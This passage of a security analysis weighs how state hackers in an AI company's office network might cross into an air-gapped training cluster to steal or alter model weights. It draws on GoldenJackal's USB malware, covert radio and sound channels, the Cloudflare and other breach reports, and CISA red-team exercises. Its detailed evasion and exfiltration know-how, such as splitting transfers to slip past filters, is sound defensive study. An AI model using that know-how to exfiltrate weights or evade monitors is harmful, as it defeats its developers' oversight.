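The drive therefore has to cross the gap four times before the first documents reach the intruders. If an employee took it in and out once a week, the documents would reach them in the second week. To recognise useful drives, GoldenDealer changed one character in a drive's startup code on the connected side and a different one on the air-gapped side. It used only drives with both marks to pass files.

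This is the clearest published case of intruders using a foothold in an ordinary network to attack an air-gapped one. They didn't need an accomplice, because the embassy's own staff carried the drives. However, ESET never saw the worm that put GoldenDealer on the drives, or the program that copied documents to them. It inferred that both existed, partly from tools the group used later. ESET's account shows which tools the group built and where it used them, but not how many air-gapped computers the group infected or how much it took from them.

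The case also doesn't show intruders waiting for an air-gapped network to be built, but the method would suit that purpose, since the worm needs only a USB drive that is used on both sides. If an AI company opened an air-gapped cluster and staff carried software into it on drives from infected office computers, malware could get in during the first week. GoldenJackal's own tools probably wouldn't work there, because they attack Windows and AI clusters generally run Linux. A state would have to write new ones, or start with the administrators' workstations if those ran Windows.

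### ESET's review of 17 frameworks

ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) then publicly known to attack air-gapped networks. The oldest and newest were about 15 years apart. All 17 were built for espionage, ran on Windows and used USB drives to cross the air gap.

ESET calls most of the known frameworks for crossing air gaps "connected" because they start from a compromised computer with Internet access, as GoldenJackal did. The rarer "offline" frameworks use an accomplice who brings a prepared drive to the target and may take the stolen files away on it. If the known frameworks are typical, most attempts to cross an air gap begin by compromising an Internet-connected computer. They may not be typical, because ESET learns about malware largely from reports that its security products send over the Internet, which products on air-gapped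 computers can't do. ESET is therefore more likely to find a framework that also infects connected computers than one that an accomplice carries in by hand.

RAND summarised this review in its 2024 report on model weights, and most of the summary holds up.

| Question | RAND's summary | ESET's article |
|---|---|---|
| Did the malware run automatically? | Almost half did when someone inserted the drive, through a software flaw | Over 75% used malicious shortcut or autorun files, either to get in or to spread inside |
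| Could the intruders send commands? | Almost half allowed it | About half only sent data out |
| How long did they go undetected? | Many operated for many years | Several were active for many years before exposure |

The figures on automatic execution measure different things. ESET's 75 per cent includes malware that used these files only to spread after getting in, and some malicious shortcuts work only when a user clicks on them. In describing how long malware went undetected, RAND changed ESET's "several" to "many". Neither gives an average, and ESET had to estimate some of the periods.

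ESET measured how long each framework was in use against any victim, so even an exact figure wouldn't show dwell time, which is how long intruders stay in one victim's network. A group could use the same tools for ten years while each victim removed them within months.

ESET's total of 17 includes three frameworks known only from Vault 7, a set of leaked CIA documents. ESET hasn't found copies of these three in use. It also counted only malware that passes information across the gap, so the total would leave out a tampered software update that did its damage inside and reported nothing back.

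Other reports describe similar attacks. Trend Micro's *Tropic Trooper’s USBferry Targets Air-Gapped Networks* describes attempts to breach the physically isolated networks of the Taiwanese and Philippine militaries. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* lists several more groups and tools that took files out on USB drives. According to *Mind The Gap* (2024), the security company Check Point reported in June 2023 on WispRider, malware that spreads by USB and could reach isolated systems. *RAMBO* (2024) notes that in August 2023 Kaspersky described similar malware, which it attributed to the spying group APT31.

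### Accidental connections

An air gap lasts only until someone connects something across it. RAND reports that many American networks for secret and top secret information automatically test whether they can communicate with the Internet. One expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

That number comes from a single unnamed expert, and RAND doesn't say whether it covers one network or many. If it covers one network, something connects that network to the outside almost six times a week. If it covers every classified network in the United States, any particular one may go years without an incident. The figure also doesn't show how long the events lasted or whether much data could have moved during them.

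Two terabytes of model weights would take about four and a half hours to copy out over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second link. A stray connection that lasted a few seconds would be too short for that, but one that a technician left in place overnight could be enough if malware inside the network was ready to use it.

RAND adds that intruders can try to cause such a connection. They might disrupt an important service, hoping that staff rushing to fix it will attach a debugging device to a system that is supposed to stay isolated.

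### Getting code in, controlling it and getting data out

Getting malicious code in is the easiest part of attacking an air-gapped network, because someone only has to carry in one infected drive once. In Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas gives the example of an administrator who downloads an installer on a compromised computer, copies it to a USB drive and then installs it on one air-gapped machine after another. Many of the attack frameworks relied on software flaws for which a fix already existed, so keeping air-gapped machines up to date would have stopped some of them. But the updates also have to come in from outside, which carries its own risk.

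Controlling the code afterwards is harder. About half of ESET's frameworks couldn't receive commands at all, and most of the others accepted only a small set, such as stealing files that matched a pattern. Each command also had to wait until somebody carried a drive across. An intruder exploring an unfamiliar training cluster this way might need months to do what could be done in an afternoon over a network.

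An intruder can avoid the delay if he knows enough about the target to write all the instructions in advance. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, carried its sabotage instructions with it. Many people believe the United States and Israel were responsible. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the attackers set up front companies to get a mechanic into the plant, where he allegedly delivered the worm by USB, and that they attacked five suppliers first. If so, much of the work took place before any code entered the air-gapped network. An intruder who has read an AI company's email for two years could likewise learn which software the cluster runs and prepare malware that needs no further orders. This supports the weak claim more than the strong one.

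Getting a model out is a different problem because of its size. ESET doesn't report how much data GoldenJackal took, but the tools' settings suggest small amounts. GoldenRobo collected documents, images, archives, and key and certificate files, but only if they had changed in the past seven days. A tool from the European attacks skipped files that were over 20 megabytes or more than 14 days old, unless their names contained words such as "pass" or "key". One of the group's upload tools sent a single attachment per email. A two-terabyte model would fill 100,000 files of 20 megabytes each.

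The table compares four ways of getting such a model across an air gap. All the rates are illustrative assumptions, and the small secret is a 256-bit encryption key.

| Method | Assumed rate | Time for a key | Time for two terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio or sound | 1,000 bits per second | Under a second | About 500 years |
| Tool that steals documents | 100 megabytes per working day | One trip | About 80 years |
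| Employee's 64-gigabyte drive, filled every working day | 64 gigabytes per trip | One trip | 32 trips, or over six weeks |
| Accomplice with a two-terabyte drive | Copying at 200 megabytes per second | One trip | One trip, after about three hours of copying |

The 80-year figure reflects what the tools were built to do. Someone who wanted weights would change the settings, and large drives are cheap. But an employee would probably notice if her drive filled up every day, and the connected computer would still have to upload everything, as the relay at the defence company did. An accomplice with access and a large drive avoids both problems, and is therefore a much more serious threat to a whole model on an air-gapped cluster than malware that depends on unsuspecting staff. The accomplice doesn't need a foothold in the office network, though intruders reading the company's mail could help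 to find someone willing.

Malware that alters the model needs neither the drive nor the upload, provided that it contains all its instructions.

### Radio, sound and the theft of keys

Researchers have shown many ways to send data out of an air-gapped computer without a drive. Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have published many of them. *RAMBO* uses radio signals from a computer's memory, and *PIXHELL* (2025) uses sound from its screen. In *SmartAttack* (2025), a smartwatch picks up the signal. *SPECTER* (October 2026) switches the power to USB ports on and off, which changes whether a plugged-in device is charging and also produces radio signals.

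These methods work only if malware is already on the computer, so they don't help an intruder get in. They also need a receiver that can pick up the signal. In 2021, ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that used these methods and advised organisations to deal with USB drives first. Such attacks would be hard for ESET to find, however, because it lacked reports from air-gapped computers. RAND gives an older example of spies using stray signals, in which the CIA placed microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy to pick up the sounds of a cipher machine.

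These channels are far too slow for a whole model. To send two terabytes in a year, a channel would have to carry about 500,000 bits per second without a break. RAND writes that many people consider leaking full weights this way infeasible, but that intruders could leak a key that decrypts them. *BeatCoin* (2018) demonstrated leaking private keys from air-gapped cryptocurrency wallets, where a thief needs only the key to take the funds.

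A key to an AI model is less useful by itself, because the thief also needs a copy of the encrypted weights. If the only copy is inside the air-gapped cluster, he can't use the key. But a company that trains a model in isolation will usually want to run it for customers somewhere else, and may keep backups at another site. If it moves or stores encrypted copies over ordinary networks, an intruder in the office could steal one there and look for the key later. LastPass's attacker likewise took encrypted credentials first and sought the keys later.

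## Intrusions that stopped at the boundary

Intruders sometimes get into an organisation's ordinary network but, as far as is publicly known, never reach its protected systems. The Internet company Cloudflare, the Dutch Ministry of Defence and the US Department of Energy have all described such intrusions. These cases are the best evidence that intruders can get into an AI company's office network without reaching the model weights.

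Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the victims. When a victim says that intruders didn't reach anything important, the intruders may have tried to cross the boundary and failed, which is evidence that the separation worked. They may also never have tried, which leaves the separation untested, or they may have crossed without the victim noticing. Failed attempts usually leave traces, such as refused logins and blocked connections, so a victim that can list the attempts offers much better evidence than one that reports only that it found nothing.

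### Cloudflare's unopened data centre

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of data centres that speeds up websites and shields them from attack. In November 2023, intruders got into its internal wiki, bug database and source code. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, published the following February by three Cloudflare executives, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, gives a detailed account. The executives believe the intruders worked for a state and wanted lasting access to the worldwide network, the enclave in this case.

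The intruders logged in with credentials stolen through Okta, which runs identity systems for other businesses. Hackers had broken into Okta and used a stolen token to enter Cloudflare's systems on 18 October. Cloudflare tried to replace thousands of exposed credentials but missed four, because staff mistakenly thought they were no longer in use. All four were for software and automated services, and the intruders began trying them nearly four weeks after the October break-in.

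| Target | Date (2023) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's Okta login | 14 November | Refused |
| Cloudflare's customer dashboard | 14 November | Refused |
| Cloud environment for an app marketplace | 14 November | Entered, but it had no access to the worldwide network |
| Wiki and bug database | 15 November | Entered |
| Source code system | 22 November | Entered; intruders gathered 76 code repositories for copying |
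| Console server in São Paulo | 22 November | Refused |
| Systems for metrics, network settings, building and releasing software, and alerts | Not given | All attempts failed |

The intruders read selectively. They opened 202 of the wiki's 194,100 pages and 36 of more than two million bug tickets. They searched for words such as "secret" and "token", and read tickets about remote access, ways around multi-factor authentication and Cloudflare's own response to the Okta breach. Most of the 76 repositories they copied dealt with backups, remote access, the identity system or the management of the worldwide network. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the copies had left its servers and assumed they had.

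Under the weak claim, a foothold would help in this way, by showing the intruders what to attack next and how. To keep their access, the intruders also created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and on 22 November they installed Sliver, a remote-control program that security testers also use, on the server that ran the bug database.

From that server they tried to get into a console server at a new data centre in São Paulo that Cloudflare had not yet put into service. Administrators use a console server to control other equipment directly, even when that equipment's normal network connection is down. An intruder who took it over might have been able to alter the site's machines before they handled any customer traffic. In a new training cluster, equipment or software that intruders had tampered with would remain compromised after they lost access to the office network.

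An access control list, a set of rules about which machines may contact which others, should have kept the console server out of reach, but Cloudflare wasn't enforcing it. The intruders still couldn't get in, and Prince and colleagues don't specify what stopped them. They attribute the intruders' failures in general to access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys, which Cloudflare enforces through a "Zero Trust" design, in which each system checks every user and device, even those already on the company's network. Most likely, the intruders could contact the console server but had no login that it would accept.

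The hardware keys probably mattered because the intruders had stolen credentials that belonged to programs. A program can't touch a physical key, so it logs in with a stored secret, and anyone who copies the secret can log in as the program. The intruders could reach whatever those programs could reach, but they couldn't log in as an employee, which required a key. A training cluster will also have many automated accounts, for backups, monitoring and software delivery, and its engineers' hardware keys won't protect those accounts.

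Cloudflare doesn't explain why it wasn't enforcing the rule, but it may have been because the site was unfinished. Builders often connect equipment before every rule is in place, so a new facility could be easier to enter in the months before it opens. The intruders seem to have tried this server because the rule wasn't enforced. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that an unopened site can be exposed to intruders in the office network, but poor evidence that states seek out unopened sites.

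### What Cloudflare did afterwards

Although the attempt had failed, Cloudflare returned the equipment in São Paulo to its manufacturers. Their forensic teams found no sign that anyone had got in, but Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway.

It also replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruders, physically separated its test systems, and wiped and reinstalled every machine in its worldwide network. The most urgent work occupied much of the technical staff from 27 November to 5 January. An AI company might find it hard to do the same. Returning the servers in one new data centre is expensive but manageable, whereas returning tens of thousands of AI chips because of an attempted login would probably delay training by months. Many companies would accept the manufacturers' inspection and keep using the hardware.

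Cloudflare's account is better evidence than most victims' accounts of their own intrusions. Cloudflare had logs of the failed attempts, so it could name systems that the intruders had tried to enter. It also hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate separately, and CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. CrowdStrike's findings are public only through Cloudflare's post, but Cloudflare admits several embarrassing mistakes in it, which makes the post more believable.

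Cloudflare's February account followed a much longer investigation, but there is reason for caution because the company had given the same kind of assurance before and been mistaken. After the October breach, it announced that its response team was able to "identify the complete scope of compromise and contain the security incident", when four stolen credentials still worked. Cloudflare had checked thousands of credentials and got four wrong, and there is no reason to think it was lying.

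Cloudflare's defences also didn't have to hold for long. On 23 November, the intruders added one of the stolen service accounts to a group of administrators. An automatic alert went off two minutes later, and staff disabled the account within another 35 minutes. By then nine days had passed since the first probe. The intruders were last active the next morning, about 44 hours after they had installed Sliver. As far as Cloudflare could tell, they never controlled an engineer's computer, so the case doesn't test the route that worked at LastPass and Safe. A probable state attacker tried to cross the boundary and failed, but it had only days to try, while the AI company's intruders have two years.

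### The Dutch research network

In 2023, the Dutch Ministry of Defence found intruders in one of its networks. The country's military and general intelligence services (MIVD and AIVD) reported in *Ministry of Defence of the Netherlands uncovers COATHANGER* (February 2024) that the effects of the intrusion "were limited because of prior network segmentation".

SoS-VO's *Chinese Hackers Infect Dutch Military Network With Malware* reports that the Dutch military network had fewer than 50 users, who worked on unclassified research with two outside institutes. The Record's *Dutch intelligence finds Chinese hackers spying on secret Defence Ministry network* calls the network secret in its headline but says in the text that the research was unclassified. It quotes the MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service, as saying that the intrusion did no damage to the main defence network because the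 system was "self-contained".

The intruders came in through a FortiGate, a firewall made by Fortinet, and installed malware that the services named Coathanger. The malware hid from the firewall's own software and survived restarts and updates. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's letter to the Senate, *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2024), attributes the intrusion to a Chinese state actor, based on the MIVD's own intelligence. It is therefore fairly well established that the intruder was state-backed, although outsiders can't check that intelligence.

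It is much less clear that the intruders tried to go further. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Spies Hack Dutch Networks With Novel Coathanger Malware* quotes the services as saying that the intruders explored the research network and took a list of user accounts from its directory server. Neither action is an attempt to enter the ministry's other networks. Intruders who explored and saw no path onwards would have done the same, as would intruders who wanted only the research.

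The separation may have helped even if nobody tested it. On a single shared network, the stolen list could have covered the whole ministry instead of a few dozen people. The services claim this benefit, but they don't claim that a boundary withstood an attack. The MIVD is part of the ministry that the intruders broke into, so this is partly a victim's account of itself, though the civilian AIVD signed it too.

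The ministry was one of many victims. In June 2024, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices* that the same state actor had got into at least 20,000 FortiGate devices within a few months in 2022 and 2023. It compromised 14,000 of them before Fortinet had disclosed the flaw. It installed lasting malware later, and only where it considered the victim relevant. The NCSC thought the actor might still have access to a significant number of victims.

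These findings support the premises that intruders arrive early and can stay. They also show a weakness in segmentation, which the research network either happened not to expose or exposed without anyone noticing. Companies use firewalls like the FortiGate to separate parts of their networks. If the same firewall model protects both the office's Internet connection and the entrance to the enclave, one undisclosed flaw might let an intruder through both. The NCSC advises organisations to assume that intruders are already inside and to segment their networks accordingly.

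### The American nuclear weapons agency

Hackers have broken into the ordinary systems of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, in at least two large campaigns. Both times, officials said the damage was limited.

The first campaign became public in December 2020. Hackers had hidden malware in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, which many government agencies used. The American government later blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the agency behind Midnight Blizzard. On 17 December, Fortune (2020) reported that the hackers had targeted the department and the NNSA, and quoted a person familiar with the matter who said the attack affected unclassified systems. According to E&E News' *‘This is bad.’ Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft*, Politico reported that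 the campaign had also hit Sandia and Los Alamos, two national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons.

A Department of Energy spokeswoman responded the next day in *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020), saying that the malware "has been isolated to business networks only" and had not affected the department's essential national security functions. She confirmed to The Hill, in *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack*, that those networks included the NNSA's. DW reported that she denied an earlier Politico story that the attack had affected national security.

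The spokeswoman qualified this finding with "at this point", and the investigation was still under way. In the statement, she described where the malware was but mentioned neither a failed attempt to reach the weapons networks nor a control that stopped one. The hackers followed up on only some of the organisations that had installed the tampered software, so malware on a business network doesn't by itself show that anyone used it to explore that network.

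Early assurances about classified networks can also change years later. The Pentagon took two years to disclose that the agent.btz worm had reached classified networks, and Microsoft said within two months that the Midnight Blizzard breach was worse than it had first reported. The Energy Department's 2020 statement came in the first days of an investigation, so it is weak evidence of what the investigation eventually found, though neither example shows that the statement was wrong.

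In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) counted the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) among hundreds of affected organisations, and reported that Microsoft had seen three Chinese groups using the flaws from as early as 7 July. A source told Bloomberg Law that the hackers weren't known to have taken any sensitive or classified information (*Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*, 2025). A department spokesman gave ProPublica the same assurance on the record, qualified with "at this time".

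The department said it was "minimally impacted" because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud service. The flaws affected only copies of SharePoint that organisations ran on their own servers, so most of the department didn't have the vulnerable software. This is a good reason for the damage to be small, but it has nothing to do with separation, since an organisation with no internal boundaries would have had the same protection.

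Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* quotes an October report by the trade publication CSO Online that the intruders had got into the Kansas City National Security Campus. The plant supplies about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. An unnamed source told CSO Online that federal responders, including staff from the National Security Agency, were at the plant by early August. The report did not establish whether the intruders were Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals.

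Slashdot's summary dates the intrusion to August, but ExecutiveBiz links it to attacks that began on 18 July. If the August date is right, the intruders entered after Microsoft had released its fixes, and the department's July statement couldn't have covered the intrusion. If the earlier date is right, the "very small number" of systems that the department mentioned in July may have included some at a weapons plant. That number could still be accurate, because it doesn't measure how important the systems were.

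Neither version shows that the intruders reached the factory's production systems or any classified network. ExecutiveBiz describes a breach of the plant's IT systems. Outside specialists have inferred that the production systems were isolated from the IT systems, but they based this on how such plants are usually built rather than on findings about this one.

A later official review does little to settle the matter. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), which covers the year to September 2025, rates the Honeywell subsidiary that runs the plant "Excellent" overall and awards it 92 per cent of the available fee. It doesn't discuss the intrusion, but the omission means little because a review of this kind isn't an incident report. The review criticises the contractor for not closing "federally issued IT corrective actions in a timely fashion", but doesn't connect this to SharePoint.

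According to the same review, the contractor delivered a "Cross Domain Solution", the usual name for a system that passes files between networks of different classification. Some of the agency's protected networks therefore probably have a guarded connection to less protected ones. If so, their safety depends on how well that connection filters files. The department did not address this in either of its public statements.

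### How much a denial is worth

| Case | Evidence of an attempt to cross | What limited the damage | Who says so | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Yes, in logs | Probably login checks | Cloudflare, after a separate check by CrowdStrike | Failed |
| Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2023 | None reported | Separation | Two Dutch intelligence services | Probably untried |
| Energy Department, 2020 | None reported | Not explained | The department, within days | Untried or unseen |
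| Energy Department, 2025 | None reported | Little use of the vulnerable software | The department and unnamed sources | Untried or unseen |

A victim's denial that intruders crossed the boundary is stronger evidence if the victim was likely to detect a crossing. Let p be the probability, before considering the denial, that the intruders crossed, and d the probability that the victim would have detected it. If victims always report what they find, the probability that the intruders crossed despite a denial is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

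Suppose the chance that the intruders crossed, p, is 30 per cent before the victim denies it (an invented figure). If the victim would have detected nine in ten crossings (d = 0.9), its denial lowers that chance to about 4 per cent. If it would have detected only two in ten (d = 0.2), the chance is still about 26 per cent, so the denial is almost no evidence. Cloudflare had logs of failed attempts and a second investigator, so its d was plausibly closer to 0.9. DigiNotar wrongly believed it had contained its intrusion, so its d was evidently low.

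The formula also assumes that victims disclose the intrusions they find. A government that discovers spies in a classified network has good reasons not to alert them, and its silence has the same effect as a lower d. The wording of public statements matters too. In November 2026, after a breach of unclassified systems at several American spy agencies, an official said there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems", according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). That could be true even if spies had quietly copied classified files, although a separate anonymous source said the breach involved no classified information.

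Assurances that an intrusion stopped at a boundary often come from anonymous sources. The Associated Press's *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) relies on one unnamed person for the claim that a breach of the Air Force's cloud platform affected no classified or mission-critical systems, and the investigation was still open at the time. The public account of the hacker who read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 has a similar weakness.

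Even if every denial is true, these cases don't refute the strong claim that a long-held foothold in the office network almost inevitably leads to the enclave. Refuting it would take a case in which intruders stayed in the office network for years, repeatedly tried to cross and failed. The intruders at Cloudflare tried but had only days. The others may have had longer, but there is no public evidence that they tried.

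An AI company could test how reliable its own denials would be by hiring testers to attempt a crossing from the office network without warning the staff who watch the logs. Over enough attempts, the share that the staff noticed would give a rough estimate of d for attackers about as skilled as the testers. That estimate would probably be too high for a state that had spent two years learning what the staff look for.

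## How often separation has stopped state intruders

The table lists the intrusions described so far in which the victim had a better-protected network behind an ordinary one. It omits victims with little or no internal boundary, such as Littleton's utility. The last column shows how well the public record supports each result.

| Case | Attacker | First foothold | Protected network | Link between them | Time to cross | Result | Evidence |
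|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Unidentified | Public web server | Certificate-signing network | Firewall exceptions, administrator's login | 2 weeks | Crossed | Strong |
| Microsoft, Storm-0558 | China | Perhaps an engineer's device | Isolated signing environment | Unknown | Unknown | Key got out; crossing unproven | Strong on the key, weak on the route |
| Microsoft, Midnight Blizzard | Russia | Old test account | Corporate email | Leftover permission | 7 weeks at most | Crossed | Strong |
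| Defence company, 2020 | North Korea (suspected) | Office computer | Restricted segment | Administrators' machines, shared router | About a month | Crossed | Strong |
| LastPass, 2022 | Unidentified | Developer's laptop | Customer backups | Engineer's home computer | Weeks | Crossed | Strong |
| Safe and Bybit, 2025 | North Korea | Safe developer's laptop | Bybit's cold wallet | Safe's website | 17 days | Crossed | Strong |
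| Ukraine, 2015 | Russia | Office computers | Grid control networks | VPN, stolen passwords | Over 6 months to the blackout | Crossed | Strong, but less so on the route |
| Triton, 2017 | Russia | Office computers | Safety controllers | Engineers' workstation | Almost a year | Crossed | Strong |
| Volt Typhoon, unnamed victim | China | Office network | Control system | Not published | Not published | Crossed | Fair |
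| Volt Typhoon, water utility | China | Office network | Control equipment | Server with saved logins | 9 months to that server | Unclear | Fair |
| Poland, large heating plant, 2025 | Russia | Firewall, then internal network | Plant controls | None reported | Up to 9 months inside | No crossing reported | Fair |
| Poland, smaller heating plant, 2025 | Russia | Wind farm | Plant controls | Shared mobile network | 11 days | Crossed | Strong |
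| agent.btz, 2008 | Foreign agency (disputed) | Military laptop | Classified networks | USB drive | Unknown | Crossed; theft unconfirmed | Fair |
| Stuxnet | US and Israel (widely believed) | Suppliers | Natanz control systems | Mechanic with a USB drive (alleged) | Unknown | Crossed | Strong, but weak on the route |
| GoldenJackal, 2019–2024 | Unidentified | Connected computer | Air-gapped computers | USB drives | Unknown | Probably crossed | Fair |
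| Cloudflare, 2023 | Probably a state | Stolen service credentials | Worldwide network | Unenforced rule at a new site | Removed after 10 days | Failed | Strong |
| Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2023 | China | Research network's firewall | Main defence network | None reported | Not published | No crossing reported | Fair |
| US Energy Department, 2020 | Russia | Tampered software update | Weapons networks | None reported | Not published | No crossing reported | Weak |
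| US Energy Department, 2025 | Unsettled | Document server | Classified and production networks | None reported | Not published | No crossing reported | Weak |

Five of these attackers aren't known to be states: those behind the DigiNotar, LastPass, GoldenJackal, agent.btz and 2025 Energy Department cases.

In nearly every case where it is known how intruders crossed into a separated network, they used something the organisation already allowed, such as a permitted connection, a working password or an employee with a drive. The crossings whose length is known took between 11 days and almost a year. The hackers in the AI company's office have two years, which would have been enough time for any of them.

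In the Bybit and smaller Polish plant cases, and reportedly in the Stuxnet case, the attackers started outside the victim's own office network, so these three crossings are not evidence of how far intruders can get from inside an office network.

### Why the table gives no rate

If we leave out the five cases where the attacker is in doubt and the two with unclear outcomes, the table has eight crossings by states and four intrusions that apparently stopped at the boundary, a crossing rate of 67 per cent. If we also count only the crossings that began in the victim's own ordinary network, the rate is 56 per cent (five of nine). Neither figure estimates how often states succeed, because crossings and stops are not equally likely to become public.

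Intrusions that cross the boundary are more likely to become public than those it stops. A power company can't hide a blackout, and Bybit couldn't hide the loss of $1.5 billion, but a company whose boundary held has little reason to announce that hackers were in its office. If crossings are k times as likely as stops to become public, and there are C published crossings and S published stops, the corrected crossing rate is C / (C + kS).

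| k | All eight crossings | The five from the victim's own network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 56% |
| 2 | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 33% | 24% |
| 10 | 17% | 11% |

Nobody has measured k, and it may be below 1 for secret government networks, as the Pentagon's long silence over agent.btz suggests.

The crossing rate could also be higher for two other reasons. First, only Cloudflare's logs show a failed attempt to cross. If the intruders in the other three stops never tried, five crossings and one stop give a rate of 83 per cent, or 56 per cent with k at 4. Second, some apparent stops may be crossings that nobody found. With k at 4 and all four stops counted, the rate from the victim's own network is 24 per cent, or 43 per cent if one stop in four was really an unseen crossing. The same cases therefore fit a rate as low as 11 per cent or as high as 83 per cent, depending on numbers that nobody has.

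### Three exercises with known outcomes

Red teams, authorised testers who attack an organisation to see how far they get, avoid part of this problem. They know what they tried, so they can report failures as well as successes. CISA has published detailed accounts of three such exercises, without naming the organisations.

| | Infrastructure operator, 2022 | Federal agency, 2023 | Infrastructure operator, published November 2024 |
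|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Two phished employees | Unpatched web server, then a phished employee | Backdoor left on a web server by an earlier security test |
| Time | Three months | Five months before CISA told the defenders | About three months |
| Office directory | Taken over | Taken over | Taken over in about two weeks |
| Sensitive systems | Neither of the two target servers | Several, plus a partner organisation | Several, but not the industrial control network |
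| What blocked the testers | A second login check; lack of time | Lack of Windows passwords, for a while | No path found; defenders removed some access |
| What defenders noticed | Nothing in the covert phase | A few traces, which they didn't connect | Much of the activity on Linux machines, after a warning from CISA |

In the 2022 exercise (CISA, 2023), the testers targeted a large organisation with sites across the United States. They got from a phished employee's workstation to a misconfigured document server, and from there to the servers that run the office directory at one site. They copied the secret that the directory uses to sign its logins, which nobody had changed for more than ten years, and could then forge a login for any account at that site.

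The testers' targets were two servers on separate networks. The servers' administrators used workstations behind their own firewalls, but the company's ordinary device-management system also controlled those workstations. The testers took over the system and used it to install their program on an administrator's computer. Depending on a shared system like this makes two-person approval fragile.

On that computer, the testers found a connection to a jump host that the administrator had already opened and authenticated. They planned to reuse it to reach one of the target servers. Documents on the computer listed a block of about 65,000 cloud addresses that the organisation trusted, and the testers obtained one from the same cloud provider. The covert phase ended before they could carry out the plan. At the other server, a prompt for a second proof of identity stopped them, and they ran out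 of time to look for a way around it. The separation held, but it was tested for only three months, and the testers thought they had found a way past it.

The testers then tried to get caught by taking 13 actions that should have alerted the defenders. The defenders had no reported reaction to ten of them, including the transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. If defenders noticed crossings at the same rate, d in the earlier formula for denials would be 3/13, or 0.23. A denial from this organisation would then lower an estimated 30 per cent probability of a crossing only to 25 per cent.

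### A network that only passwords divided

The 2023 exercise is the best test of separate accounts. CISA imitated a state's operation without warning the agency's defenders. The testers broke into a part of the network that ran Solaris, an operating system used mostly on servers, and eventually controlled all of that part. But they couldn't get into the Windows part, which held the office computers, because they had no passwords that worked there.

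They got in separately by phishing an employee. In an open shared folder, they found a file of passwords left behind by a former employee, including two for powerful accounts. Nobody had changed those two passwords in over eight years. They used them to get into a jump host, waited for one of the most senior administrators to log in, and stole that administrator's session, which gave them the whole Windows network. The most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection.

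Once they had Windows passwords, the testers confirmed that they could move between the two parts unnoticed. The network path had therefore been open all along, and only the separate accounts had kept them out. This is fairly good evidence that separate accounts can delay an intruder even where the firewalls are poor, though here one carelessly kept file on the other side ended the delay.

The directory also trusted the directories of other government bodies. The testers went through one partner's directory to a second partner and took over a machine there, although neither partner was the original target. Intruders could likewise move in either direction between an AI company's training cluster and a cloud provider or contractor whose accounts the cluster accepts.

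The defenders missed noisy activity as well as quiet activity. A fault in one of the testers' programs caused 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools didn't flag it as unusual. Copying out two terabytes of weights at that rate would take 250 afternoons. Security software had quarantined several of the testers' programs, but staff didn't always read its alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange behaviour on the Solaris machines without the security team knowing.

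### A control network that testers didn't reach

In the third exercise, described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a security product that the testers hadn't known about stopped their phishing malware. This was the clearest successful defence in the exercises, but the testers got in instead through a backdoor that someone had probably left on a public web server during an earlier security test. They collected 61 private login keys from a shared drive and took control of the office directory in about two weeks. They then used a server that managed the organisation's Linux machines to get into six sensitive systems.

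They never found a path to the network that held the industrial equipment, but they reached a database fed by that equipment and logged in to a status and alarm screen with a user's saved credentials. They had little time left to explore the screen and found no way to take over the devices behind it. As in DigiNotar's case, people outside the protected area could use part of it remotely.

The testers also tried a method that doesn't need a network path. They infected workstations that administrators used on sensitive networks the office network couldn't reach, then waited several weeks for someone to connect one to such a network. None of the machines ever contacted them from a new network. Either nobody moved the machines, or the malware couldn't send a message out from where they went. In the second case, the malware may still have crossed the gap.

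This organisation's defenders did better than the other two groups, but they had help from CISA, which reported the backdoor to the organisation at once because the testers thought it was so dangerous. The report prompted a search, and the defenders removed the testers from all but four machines and delayed their access to many sensitive systems. The two sides later agreed that the defenders would watch without intervening, so the exercise doesn't show whether they would have stopped the testers.

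The testers also got data out of this network. A web filter probably blocked their first attempt to send a gigabyte, so they split it into 100-megabyte pieces, which got through. Hours later, the defenders blocked the address the testers were using. Sending two terabytes this way would take 20,000 pieces and give an alert defender far more time to notice, but limiting the size of each transfer doesn't prevent the theft of a large file.

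### What three exercises can show

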